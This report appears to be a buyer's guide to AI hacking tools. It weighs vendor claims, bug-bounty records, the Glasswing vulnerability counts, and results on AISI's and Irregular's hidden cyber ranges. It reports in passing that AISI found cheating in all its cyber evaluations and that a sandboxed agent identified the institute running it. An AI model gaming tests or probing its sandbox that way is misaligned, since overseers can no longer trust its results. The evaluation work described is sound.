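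For example, a vendor might state that version 4.1 of its product, as sold, solved 80 of 104 XBOW challenges in March 2026. It would explain that the product ran on a named model with standard safeguards, had one attempt of up to an hour at each challenge, and was given no source code or challenge descriptions. It would also say which repaired copy of the benchmark it used, count any challenge that failed to start as unsolved, and supply the logs. This score is lower than the 96% and 99% scores in circulation, but the buyer's engineers could repeat the test.

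## What bug-bounty rankings and vulnerability counts show

Vendors can largely avoid the problem of leaked answers by testing their tools on real software and reporting previously unknown flaws. These flaws have no existing write-ups for a model to have memorised or an agent to look up. The software's owner, not the vendor, also judges each report.

A tool may still have benefited from public information about earlier flaws or fixes. A developer may have publicly fixed the flaw before the tool reported it, and new flaws often resemble old ones. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes from a Mythos scan of curl, whose development Stenberg leads. The scan used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants. Human researchers do the same, so the technique is fair, but a bank's private code may have no such list.

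A bigger problem is that a vulnerability count doesn't show how many targets the vendor tested. A vendor that reports 500 new flaws may have tested 600 websites or 60,000. The count also leaves out what the search cost, how much people helped, how many reports the websites' owners rejected and how serious the accepted ones were.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws. Some run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and others run disclosure programmes, which generally don't. In June 2025, XBOW announced that its tool had reached first place in the platform's US ranking. By August it was first worldwide. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) took the worldwide ranking as proof that AI can match human security research.

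According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the country ranking depends on "reputation" gained. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the current points, which may differ from those used in 2025. An accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds 10 to 50, depending on how it compares with the programme's other bounties. A duplicate can earn 2. An "informative" report, which the owner notes but doesn't treat as a flaw to fix, earns nothing. The sender loses 5 points for a report judged not applicable, unless they withdraw it, and 10 for spam.

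These rules favour volume. Someone who sends 20 reports to unpaid programmes and has them all accepted gains 140 points, and so does someone who sends 100, of which 20 are accepted and 80 are marked informative. Another HackerOne measure, Signal, would distinguish them. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines it as the average reputation per report, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, so the first person would score 7 and the second 1.4. XBOW's announcement gives its rank but not its Signal.

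XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of the company's reports. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060, and the outcome categories it lists add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly by disclosure programmes that went no further | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

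Programme owners accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%, with another 158 undecided. The acceptance rate rises to 72% if duplicates count as real flaws. Counting only resolved flaws gives 12% of all submissions, including the undecided ones. XBOW writes in the same post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but its own figures contradict this.

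XBOW says many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain flaws, such as those in other companies' software. A commenter in a discussion copied on frontpage counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney, but 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Differences in the two companies' rules could explain much of the gap. An acceptance rate therefore depends partly on which programmes the vendor chose.

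XBOW's severity figures don't show how many of the accepted flaws were serious. XBOW reports that owners classified its submissions over 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 ratings are more than twice the 433 reports that owners had accepted in total, so at least 452 ratings must belong to reports that were duplicates, rejected or still undecided.

XBOW also chose its targets carefully. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW built a scoring system to rank them by features such as login forms, protective filters and the number of reachable pages. It also grouped near-identical sites to avoid duplicate work. This is sensible for a bounty hunter, who can skip a difficult site and try the next, but a bank wants to know what the tool will find on its own site. For that, the bank would need to know how many sites XBOW's tool tested without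 finding anything.

### What people did

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people choose the target, may supply extra information such as login details, and validate the findings. HackerOne requires this validation for automated tools. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, says there was "No human in the loop for any of it", but later adds that people reviewed the findings before submission. Both statements can be true if "the loop" covers only discovery and exploitation.

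The review still affects the acceptance rate. If the tool produced 1,100 findings and the reviewers stopped 40, the 49% would mostly reflect the tool, but if it produced 3,000 and they stopped 1,940, the 49% would largely reflect the reviewers. XBOW doesn't report how many they stopped in either post. Before the review, XBOW's automatic validators had already filtered the findings, and some of those validators used a language model rather than ordinary code.

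A former security researcher who is building a company in the same field is much more sceptical of the record. The researcher says XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties about two years after opening its account. The researcher also cites a colleague who looked at the leaderboard's categories and found that roughly 90% of XBOW's ranking score came from cross-site scripting (XSS), which is comparatively easy to find automatically. A commenter speaking for XBOW conceded in the frontpage thread that there were "a lot of XSS" reports, and said this was because the flaw is so common.

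The two accounts agree on most of the facts. A tool that sent many reports to unpaid programmes would be expected to earn little, so its low earnings are little evidence of whether the flaws were real. But the ranking can't support Waisman's claim about human-level research, because a machine can climb it by sending more reports than a person could write. It is fairer to conclude that by mid-2025 XBOW's tool, with staff checking its output, could find hundreds of real flaws in other companies' live websites. No benchmark score in the previous sections shows that much. The record also predates a switch to GPT-5, which Ziegler says more than doubled the agent's performance.

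In August 2025, HackerOne announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that its leaderboard would separate individuals from AI-powered groups. It said automated hackers did well at finding flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery, while individuals still found most of the high-impact ones. HackerOne sells access to those individuals, so it has a commercial interest in making that claim. Its newer reward scheme, the *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, gives 3 points for a low-severity flaw, 50 for a critical one and none for reports to unpaid disclosure programmes. Most of XBOW's 303 triaged reports would have earned no points under this scheme.

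### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview on their own code. They had the stronger of the two versions that outsiders tested. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Outsiders could not check most of these because the industry convention is to keep new flaws private for up to 90 days while developers fix them.

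Epoch AI looked at published vulnerabilities instead. At 21 organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Publication lags behind discovery, so both figures were likely to grow.

The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. If the 21 organisations spent five times as much on searching as before, a 3.6-fold rise would mean they found fewer flaws for the same money. Epoch AI has doubts about the model's advantage in finding flaws largely because of this uncertainty over spending.

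Mozilla's results come closer to a comparison of models. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's account doesn't give the budget for either search, and the one with Mythos Preview may have been much larger.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published more of the denominators. The model reported 23,019 potential flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic projects from this that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This projection assumes that the 1,752 were typical of the 6,202. The 90.6% figure does not cover the 16,817 findings that the model rated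 lower, which were not part of the assessment.

By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and objected to the lack of detail. The low number of patches was weak evidence against the findings at that stage, because most developers were still within the 90 days and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

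Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger after nearly five months. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Developers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, takes the withdrawals as a reason to doubt the true-positive rate of about 91%. But they make up only 9% of the ledger, which would fit that rate if the other reports held up. Most of those other reports (2,096) were still waiting for a confirmed fix.

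Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A buyer who pays for serious flaws should use the maintainers' rating. Garrity also found that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that the dashboard showed 421 findings patched while the ledger showed 202.

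### The view from curl

Before Mythos, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had checked curl and led to 200–300 bug fixes in less than a year. Besides the one low-severity flaw mentioned earlier, the Mythos report of May 2026 listed four "confirmed" vulnerabilities that the maintainers rejected after several hours of work. Three were limitations already documented by curl, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives, while Stenberg counts only three because the ordinary bug was real. The report also listed about 20 other bugs, almost none of them false.

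Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". The comparison with earlier tools puts Mythos at a disadvantage, as Stenberg partly acknowledges, because those tools ran first, when the easy bugs were still there to find.

Later reports show that curl still had many flaws after Mythos scanned it, so a short report from a strong tool was poor evidence that few remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for curl, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. If all 18 were there when Mythos scanned it, the scan found one of them. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced 22 more, including one rated high severity, a level that curl had assigned only twice since 2021. By November the year's total was 81.

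In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a newer test of an Anthropic product. OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, because following its advice would have created the reported flaw. So 91% of the findings identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The 11% is somewhat lower than it would have been before the maintainers' recent move to a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

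Accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but in May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly because they hope others will share the work.

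### The UK government's hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons in 2026 in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to search the government's public code. In a month they made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker run code or bypass a login. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

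*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The Centre more modestly calls the 407 "findings", says staff already knew about some of them and had other protections in place, and claims repairs only for critical and high-risk issues. It doesn't say how many findings were both new and real.

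The month's tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff costs. In one team, a person checked every line of the model's output and dealt with the false positives.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its own cloud systems, it found that token costs can be misleading. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, and that one model found a five-step attack for under £150. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. It also took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the rest.

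### Cost per confirmed flaw

A buyer can add the cost of running the tool to the cost of checking its findings, then divide the total by the number of flaws that the software's owner confirms. Suppose two tools search the same bank's software and each finds 20 confirmed flaws. Checking each finding takes two hours, at £80 an hour.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | £2,000 | £12,000 |
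| Findings to check | 25 | 300 |
| Cost of checking | £4,000 | £48,000 |
| Total | £6,000 | £60,000 |
| Confirmed flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | £300 | £3,000 |

Both vendors can advertise 20 new flaws, but each one costs ten times as much with tool B. Most of the difference comes from staff time, which doesn't appear on the vendor's invoices.

Severity could change the buyer's choice. If only one of tool A's flaws is serious and ten of tool B's are, each serious flaw costs £6,000 to find with either tool. The buyer might then prefer tool B, because it finds nine serious flaws that tool A doesn't. The figures are comparable only because both tools searched the same code in the same state. A tool run after three others have searched the code, as Mythos was at curl, will have a higher cost per flaw because fewer flaws are left to find.

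### Records to request

A vendor's best-known discoveries are weak evidence of how its tool usually performs, so the buyer should ask for every job in a fixed period, such as the last six months, including those that found nothing. For each job, the vendor should give the type of target, the access the tool had, the product version, the running cost, and the hours its own staff spent on setup and review.

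A separate list should include every finding the tool originally produced, not only those the vendor sent to the customer. Each entry should show whether the vendor's staff removed the finding, whether the owner accepted it, the reason for any rejection, and the severity each side assigned. Duplicates, known issues and ordinary bugs should stay in the list, labelled as such. If a finding has a public advisory, the entry should include the advisory number so that the buyer can look it up and check that nobody had already fixed the flaw.

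Customers' names are often confidential, but the vendor can replace them with codes. The buyer can then pick a few codes at random and ask the vendor to arrange calls with those customers, who can say how many hours their staff spent checking the findings.

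## Tests on hidden targets and private cyber ranges

In a hidden test, an independent tester chooses and prepares held-out targets, which are systems or tasks that neither the vendor nor the model has had access to, and runs the tool against them under fixed conditions. A vendor's field record, by contrast, covers targets that the vendor or its customers chose. Live competitions also supply fresh tasks, but a buyer has no say in what they contain.

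### Building a held-out test

Testers first need targets with no published solution. The UK's AISI began by commissioning its own CTF challenges and adapting public ones. It then turned to building whole networks because, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a typical public challenge runs on a few Linux containers that can all reach one another, while a company's network has Windows machines, firewalls between departments and many dead ends. Software can assemble a range automatically from stock parts, but Ghanem points out that this makes it hard to include realistic links between machines, such as a document on one that reveals how another part of the network is set up.

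The builder must also decide whether to plant flaws. With planted flaws, the tester knows how many there are and can calculate an exploit-finding rate. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, as NIST discovered when it added flaws to real programs. A test on well-configured real software with no planted flaws is more realistic, but a failed run may mean either that the tool is weak or that there is no way in.

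The builder of a planted flaw needs to supply a working exploit to prove that the flaw is real. A trial by people who don't know the answer then shows whether an attacker could find it in the time allowed, and may reveal an easier route that the builder overlooked. The many players in public competitions provide such trials for free, but the owner of a private test has to recruit testers. A failed trial doesn't prove that a target is impossible to solve. If each tester has a 50% chance of solving it, three independent testers will all fail one time in eight.

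Every tool should get the same starting access, time and spending limit, because these can decide the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A tool that fails within its test budget might therefore succeed with a larger one.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

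The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

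In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview therefore scored 69% by steps completed but 30% by finished attacks, while Opus 4.6 scored 50% and 0%. The step count is more informative for comparing weak tools, which would all score zero on finished attacks. It can also mislead, because a vendor could advertise that its tool completes 69% of an attack when it finishes the attack in only 3 of 10 runs.

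A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten runs are too few to show that this version was better on this range. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

The stronger evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The later version was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned that its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A score of zero doesn't show where a model got stuck, which is a good reason to ask for the logs of failed runs.

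Neither range had staff or software actively defending it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Windows accounts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

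A model started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but it had no login for the network's Windows domains. It had to recover the password hash of the research section's built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that can be enough to take control.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
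| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded without human help in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%. Twelve more runs on the same range would narrow that interval but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

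GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had reported that it achieved the best result on The Last Ones, an easier range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A buyer with a well-defended network would therefore have learned little from that lead. Until the Astra models succeeded at Zero Energy, nobody could tell from Sol's failures whether the range was difficult or impossible.

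Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This headline run was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Several conditions made the range easier to attack than a real network of the same design. A router setup error let a model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI had intended the model to break into the outer machines first, so the results are weak evidence that the models could have done so. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on nested virtual machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets from a machine's memory. The software also lacked the latest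 security updates.

Automated endpoint protection was running in Zero Energy, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. This matters less to a buyer who needs an ordinary penetration test, where the owner may have told its security staff to let the intrusion continue. But a threat-led test is partly meant to establish whether security staff notice the attack, and Zero Energy provides almost no evidence about that.

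The network also had no real users, old systems or cloud services. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that fully on-premises networks are now uncommon. These differences could make a real company easier or harder to attack, because old systems often have more flaws but a large network takes longer to search.

Despite these limits, the result is good evidence of a large advance in autonomous hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range, and AISI says the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The result is much weaker evidence that either of the successful models could break into a particular bank unnoticed.

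### Irregular's private tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, keeps the scenarios in its CyScenarioBench private. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, staff study a real incident, identify the decisions the attackers faced, and draw these up as an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes and what each requires. They then build a new network around the tree. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to an attack and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Irregular acknowledges that such environments can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour in a real organisation.

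Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real phones, databases and other systems, with no planted flaws. The paper *FrontierCyber* describes how the company makes such a test repeatable. Every model gets the same system, starting position and goal, and a hidden string proves success. The testers also leave markers that reveal partial progress. For example, they install an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate access to the list of installed apps, so if a model attacking through the browser mentions that name, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

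When a challenge has no planned route, nobody knows in advance how hard it is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as the software's complexity and the strength of its defences, and sorts the challenges into four bands. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
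| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |

The totals rose considerably, but the difficulty bands don't predict difficulty well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular advises against relying on the predicted difficulty of any single challenge. A vendor's claim to solve "hard" challenges in a test like this therefore needs independent support, such as results from human testers.

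On a suite of smaller tasks, the newer model scored 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The newer model averaged 100% on the suite's network attack tasks and on its vulnerability research and exploitation tasks. This fits the caution about Zero Energy, because a model can get much better at breaking in without getting similarly better at avoiding detection.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", while AISI reported that the same model beat a hardened network every time. These findings are compatible because the tests had different targets, goals and defences. AISI's network, Zero Energy, lacked some standard Windows protections and gave the models extra access by mistake, whereas FrontierCyber, which Irregular used, is meant to preserve the defences of the real systems it includes. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a buyer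 should ask which defences were switched on.

Irregular did this assessment with OpenAI and praised OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" in the same post. A tester that depends on AI developers for access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Irregular did publish some unflattering results, including the lack of progress on evasion. But outsiders can't repeat the tests, so readers must rely on Irregular's judgement about which challenges to include and what counts as a solution.

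### DARPA's contest with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested complete systems instead of models alone. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the contest and its design in *SoK*.

The organisers based most of the flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them anew by hand, so that no AI model could have trained on them. Eight of the challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find real ones. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Before the final, the teams and organisers held three unscored rounds on separate challenges to fix problems with the systems and the contest.

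DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 repairs for them. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the discovery rate 77%. It corrected the total after a review, which raised the rate without any new discoveries. The same announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

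These totals combine the work of seven systems, so they don't show how many flaws a buyer would have found with just one. The pooled results of the ten human testers on the university network similarly hid large differences between individuals.

The contest penalised wrong answers through an accuracy multiplier. If 90% of a system's submissions on a challenge were correct, it lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6% of its points for that challenge, and at 40% it lost 13%. These figures match the formula

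multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of correct submissions. On the same curve, a system with only 20% correct would lose 41%. This is lenient by a bank's standards, since a system could be wrong half the time and keep 94% of its points. A buyer whose staff must investigate every finding would need a steeper penalty.

Other rules came closer to measuring the harm mistakes cause. A system could earn up to seven points for correctly grouping all the evidence about one flaw, or lose up to seven for getting it wrong, because a false connection wastes a developer's time. The organisers also sent the systems 13 alerts like those code scanners produce, five of them false, to test whether they could recognise a false alarm. Points also fell over time, so a last-minute submission earned half as many as an immediate one.

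Afterwards, DARPA said it would publish the challenges, the data and all seven systems. Once these are public, researchers can check the results, but the challenges are no longer much use as a hidden test.

### Why secret tests still become too easy

Secrecy keeps a test's answers out of training data, but scores can still rise as models become more capable. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did not complete any CyScenarioBench evaluation. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at least once on nine of the benchmark's ten long scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, so the benchmark can still separate strong models by that measure, but the count of scenarios solved at least once has almost reached its maximum.

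Zero Energy lasted an even shorter time, because the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The range can still expose weak tools, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare two tools that always succeed, a tester would have to use time, cost or the number of alerts each sets off.

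A tool can also pass a secret test by taking shortcuts. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the buyer still needs the log checks described earlier.

### How running a test can disclose it

Suppose a bank builds a private copy of a web shop with a hidden flaw and lets a vendor's tool attack it. The tool's harness has to send the model the pages and command output it collects. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives a description of the target and, if the attack works, the exploit and the flag. The vendor's servers may hold a copy too. Either company might train a model on these records. The vendor's engineers could also read them and adjust the product, so the target can stop being hidden even if no model is trained on it.

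The target may also reveal who is running the test. AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research. A bank should therefore use invented company names, accounts and documents, and block internet access that the tool does not need.

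A no-retention term is a contract clause that requires a company to delete the test's data after processing it and forbids training on it. The clause has to bind every company that receives the data, including the model's developer and any cloud provider. It should also cover records kept to detect misuse, because that monitoring looks for hacking commands. The clause reduces the risk of reusing a target, but a new target is still better because the buyer usually can't verify the deletion. The buyer should record its own copy of the logs during the test, because the vendor may be obliged to delete the originals.

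Running the model on the buyer's own computers gives stronger protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that organisations can host open-weight models, which anyone can download, without sending data to the developer. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46.

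This does not help if the vendor's product depends on a closed model, but the buyer can still try out its own targets on a locally hosted model before any vendor sees them. If the local model solves a target, the target is possible and may be too easy. If the model fails, the buyer still needs a human trial to check that the target can be solved.

### Rotation and reserve targets

Rotation means replacing targets after use. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra on recent flaws because the original ExploitBench could no longer distinguish between models. FrontierCyber has to change anyway, since its real systems receive updates and Irregular reports the flaws that models discover. Finding a flaw that is already public doesn't show that a model can discover unknown ones.

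Irregular records a dated snapshot of all the systems and rules, but warns that this alone doesn't make comparisons over time fair. If one model runs in June and another in September, the second may benefit from information published in between. A buyer comparing two vendors should test both in the same period.

A buyer can use reserve targets to check whether a leak has affected the results. Suppose the buyer builds 40 targets and randomly assigns 20 to this year's test and 20 to a reserve that no vendor sees. The next year, the tool solves 18 of the used targets and 10 of the reserve ones. If the tool had gained no advantage from the earlier test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in only about one in 70 such tests. Random assignment rules out any consistent difference in difficulty, the main problem in comparing old CTF tasks with new ones. With only 10 targets in each group,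 the same success rates (9 and 5 solved) would not be convincing.

Once the vendor's tool has attacked the hidden targets, they are no longer hidden, so the buyer needs to keep building new ones. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers ready-made and custom ranges. A ready-made range is quicker to set up, but the buyer should ask which vendors and AI developers have already used it.

### Checking a test that is secret

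A secret test may contain mistakes like those that outsiders found in public benchmarks, but a vendor that scores badly because of such a mistake can't prove it. Even Zero Energy, which had expert builders and a government review, contained a router error that changed the starting conditions. AISI disclosed the error, but readers couldn't have found it themselves.

A third party can review a secret test under a confidentiality agreement, as the National Cyber Security Centre did with Zero Energy's security design. The reviewer should also see the scoring rules and a sample of the logs. A government can restrict a test further by classifying it, as with one US benchmark, but this makes outside checks even harder.

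Testers can also wait to publish a target until they no longer need it. DARPA took this approach with the AI Cyber Challenge, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* announced plans to publish the full workings of one private challenge. A single example shows readers what kind of task the test contains, but the tester may have picked an unusually good one, so a randomly chosen example would be better evidence.

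Before the test begins, the buyer can give the vendors a cryptographic fingerprint of the targets and answer key. This is a short string, computed from the files, that changes if anyone alters them. Vendors can't use it to work out the answers, provided the files also contain a long random string, which prevents them from checking guesses against the fingerprint. When the buyer later releases the files, the vendors can confirm that nobody changed the answers after seeing the results, though they may still dispute whether the answers were right.

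It makes sense for a buyer to keep the targets secret until bids close, then show each vendor the evidence for its own failures. A vendor can then challenge a faulty target, and the buyer can correct every vendor's score. The buyer has to remove each target shown this way from the hidden set.

### Why a model's result doesn't carry over to a product

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. A vendor may be unable to disable them, and its product may also have much tighter time and token limits. A four-hour limit would have stopped even the run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and half of the successful runs took at least 15.4 hours. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a product that uses the same model but stops after 10 million might never get far enough to succeed.

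*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that how well the harness suited the model changed performance by a factor of up to 2.6 in attack-and-defence contests. AISI noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results on Zero Energy, so a specialised tool could do better there than the same model did in AISI's test.

According to The Decoder, when XBOW tested Mythos Preview, removing access to the running system reduced performance more than removing the source code, even on tasks where the flaw was entirely in the code. A product that only reads code could therefore perform well below what its model can do. XBOW also found that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time was often as good as using Mythos Preview, or better, and cost less. XBOW sells a harness that can use different models, so this conclusion suits its business, but the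 AI Cyber Challenge provides some independent support. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits, which finished second, avoided high-end reasoning models and instead divided the work into well-defined tasks that cheaper models could do.

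## Past disputes over the testing of security products

Vendors and testers of security products disputed tests long before AI hacking tools existed. They have gone to court over whether anyone may test a product without the vendor's consent and over who sets the rules for testing. Testing laboratories have caught vendors submitting a product that differed from the one they sold. Most of these tests measured how well a product stops attacks, so only part of this history applies to tools that carry out attacks.

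### A licence that barred reviews

In July 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls (programs that filter network traffic). One was Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, which also sold McAfee antivirus software. According to the court decision in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, the magazine apparently asked the company for permission and went ahead after it refused. Gauntlet did badly. Network Associates protested by quoting text from many of its disks and its download page, where it told customers not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent.

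New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company and won in January 2003. The text called the restrictions "rules and regulations" and told customers to read the licence agreement before installing the software, but the agreement didn't mention the restrictions and stated that it was the entire contract. The court held that the text was deceptive because a customer who read both could conclude that some outside law prohibited reviews. The attorney general had to show only that the text could mislead customers, not that it had.

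The court banned Network Associates from selling software with that text and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews again. It did not outlaw such restrictions in general. Network Associates had argued that they were normal in the industry and submitted other companies' licences as evidence. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* also describes benchmarking bans as common in database licences, where they had become a major obstacle to research. A vendor can avoid the mistake that lost Network Associates the case by stating a ban plainly in the contract itself.

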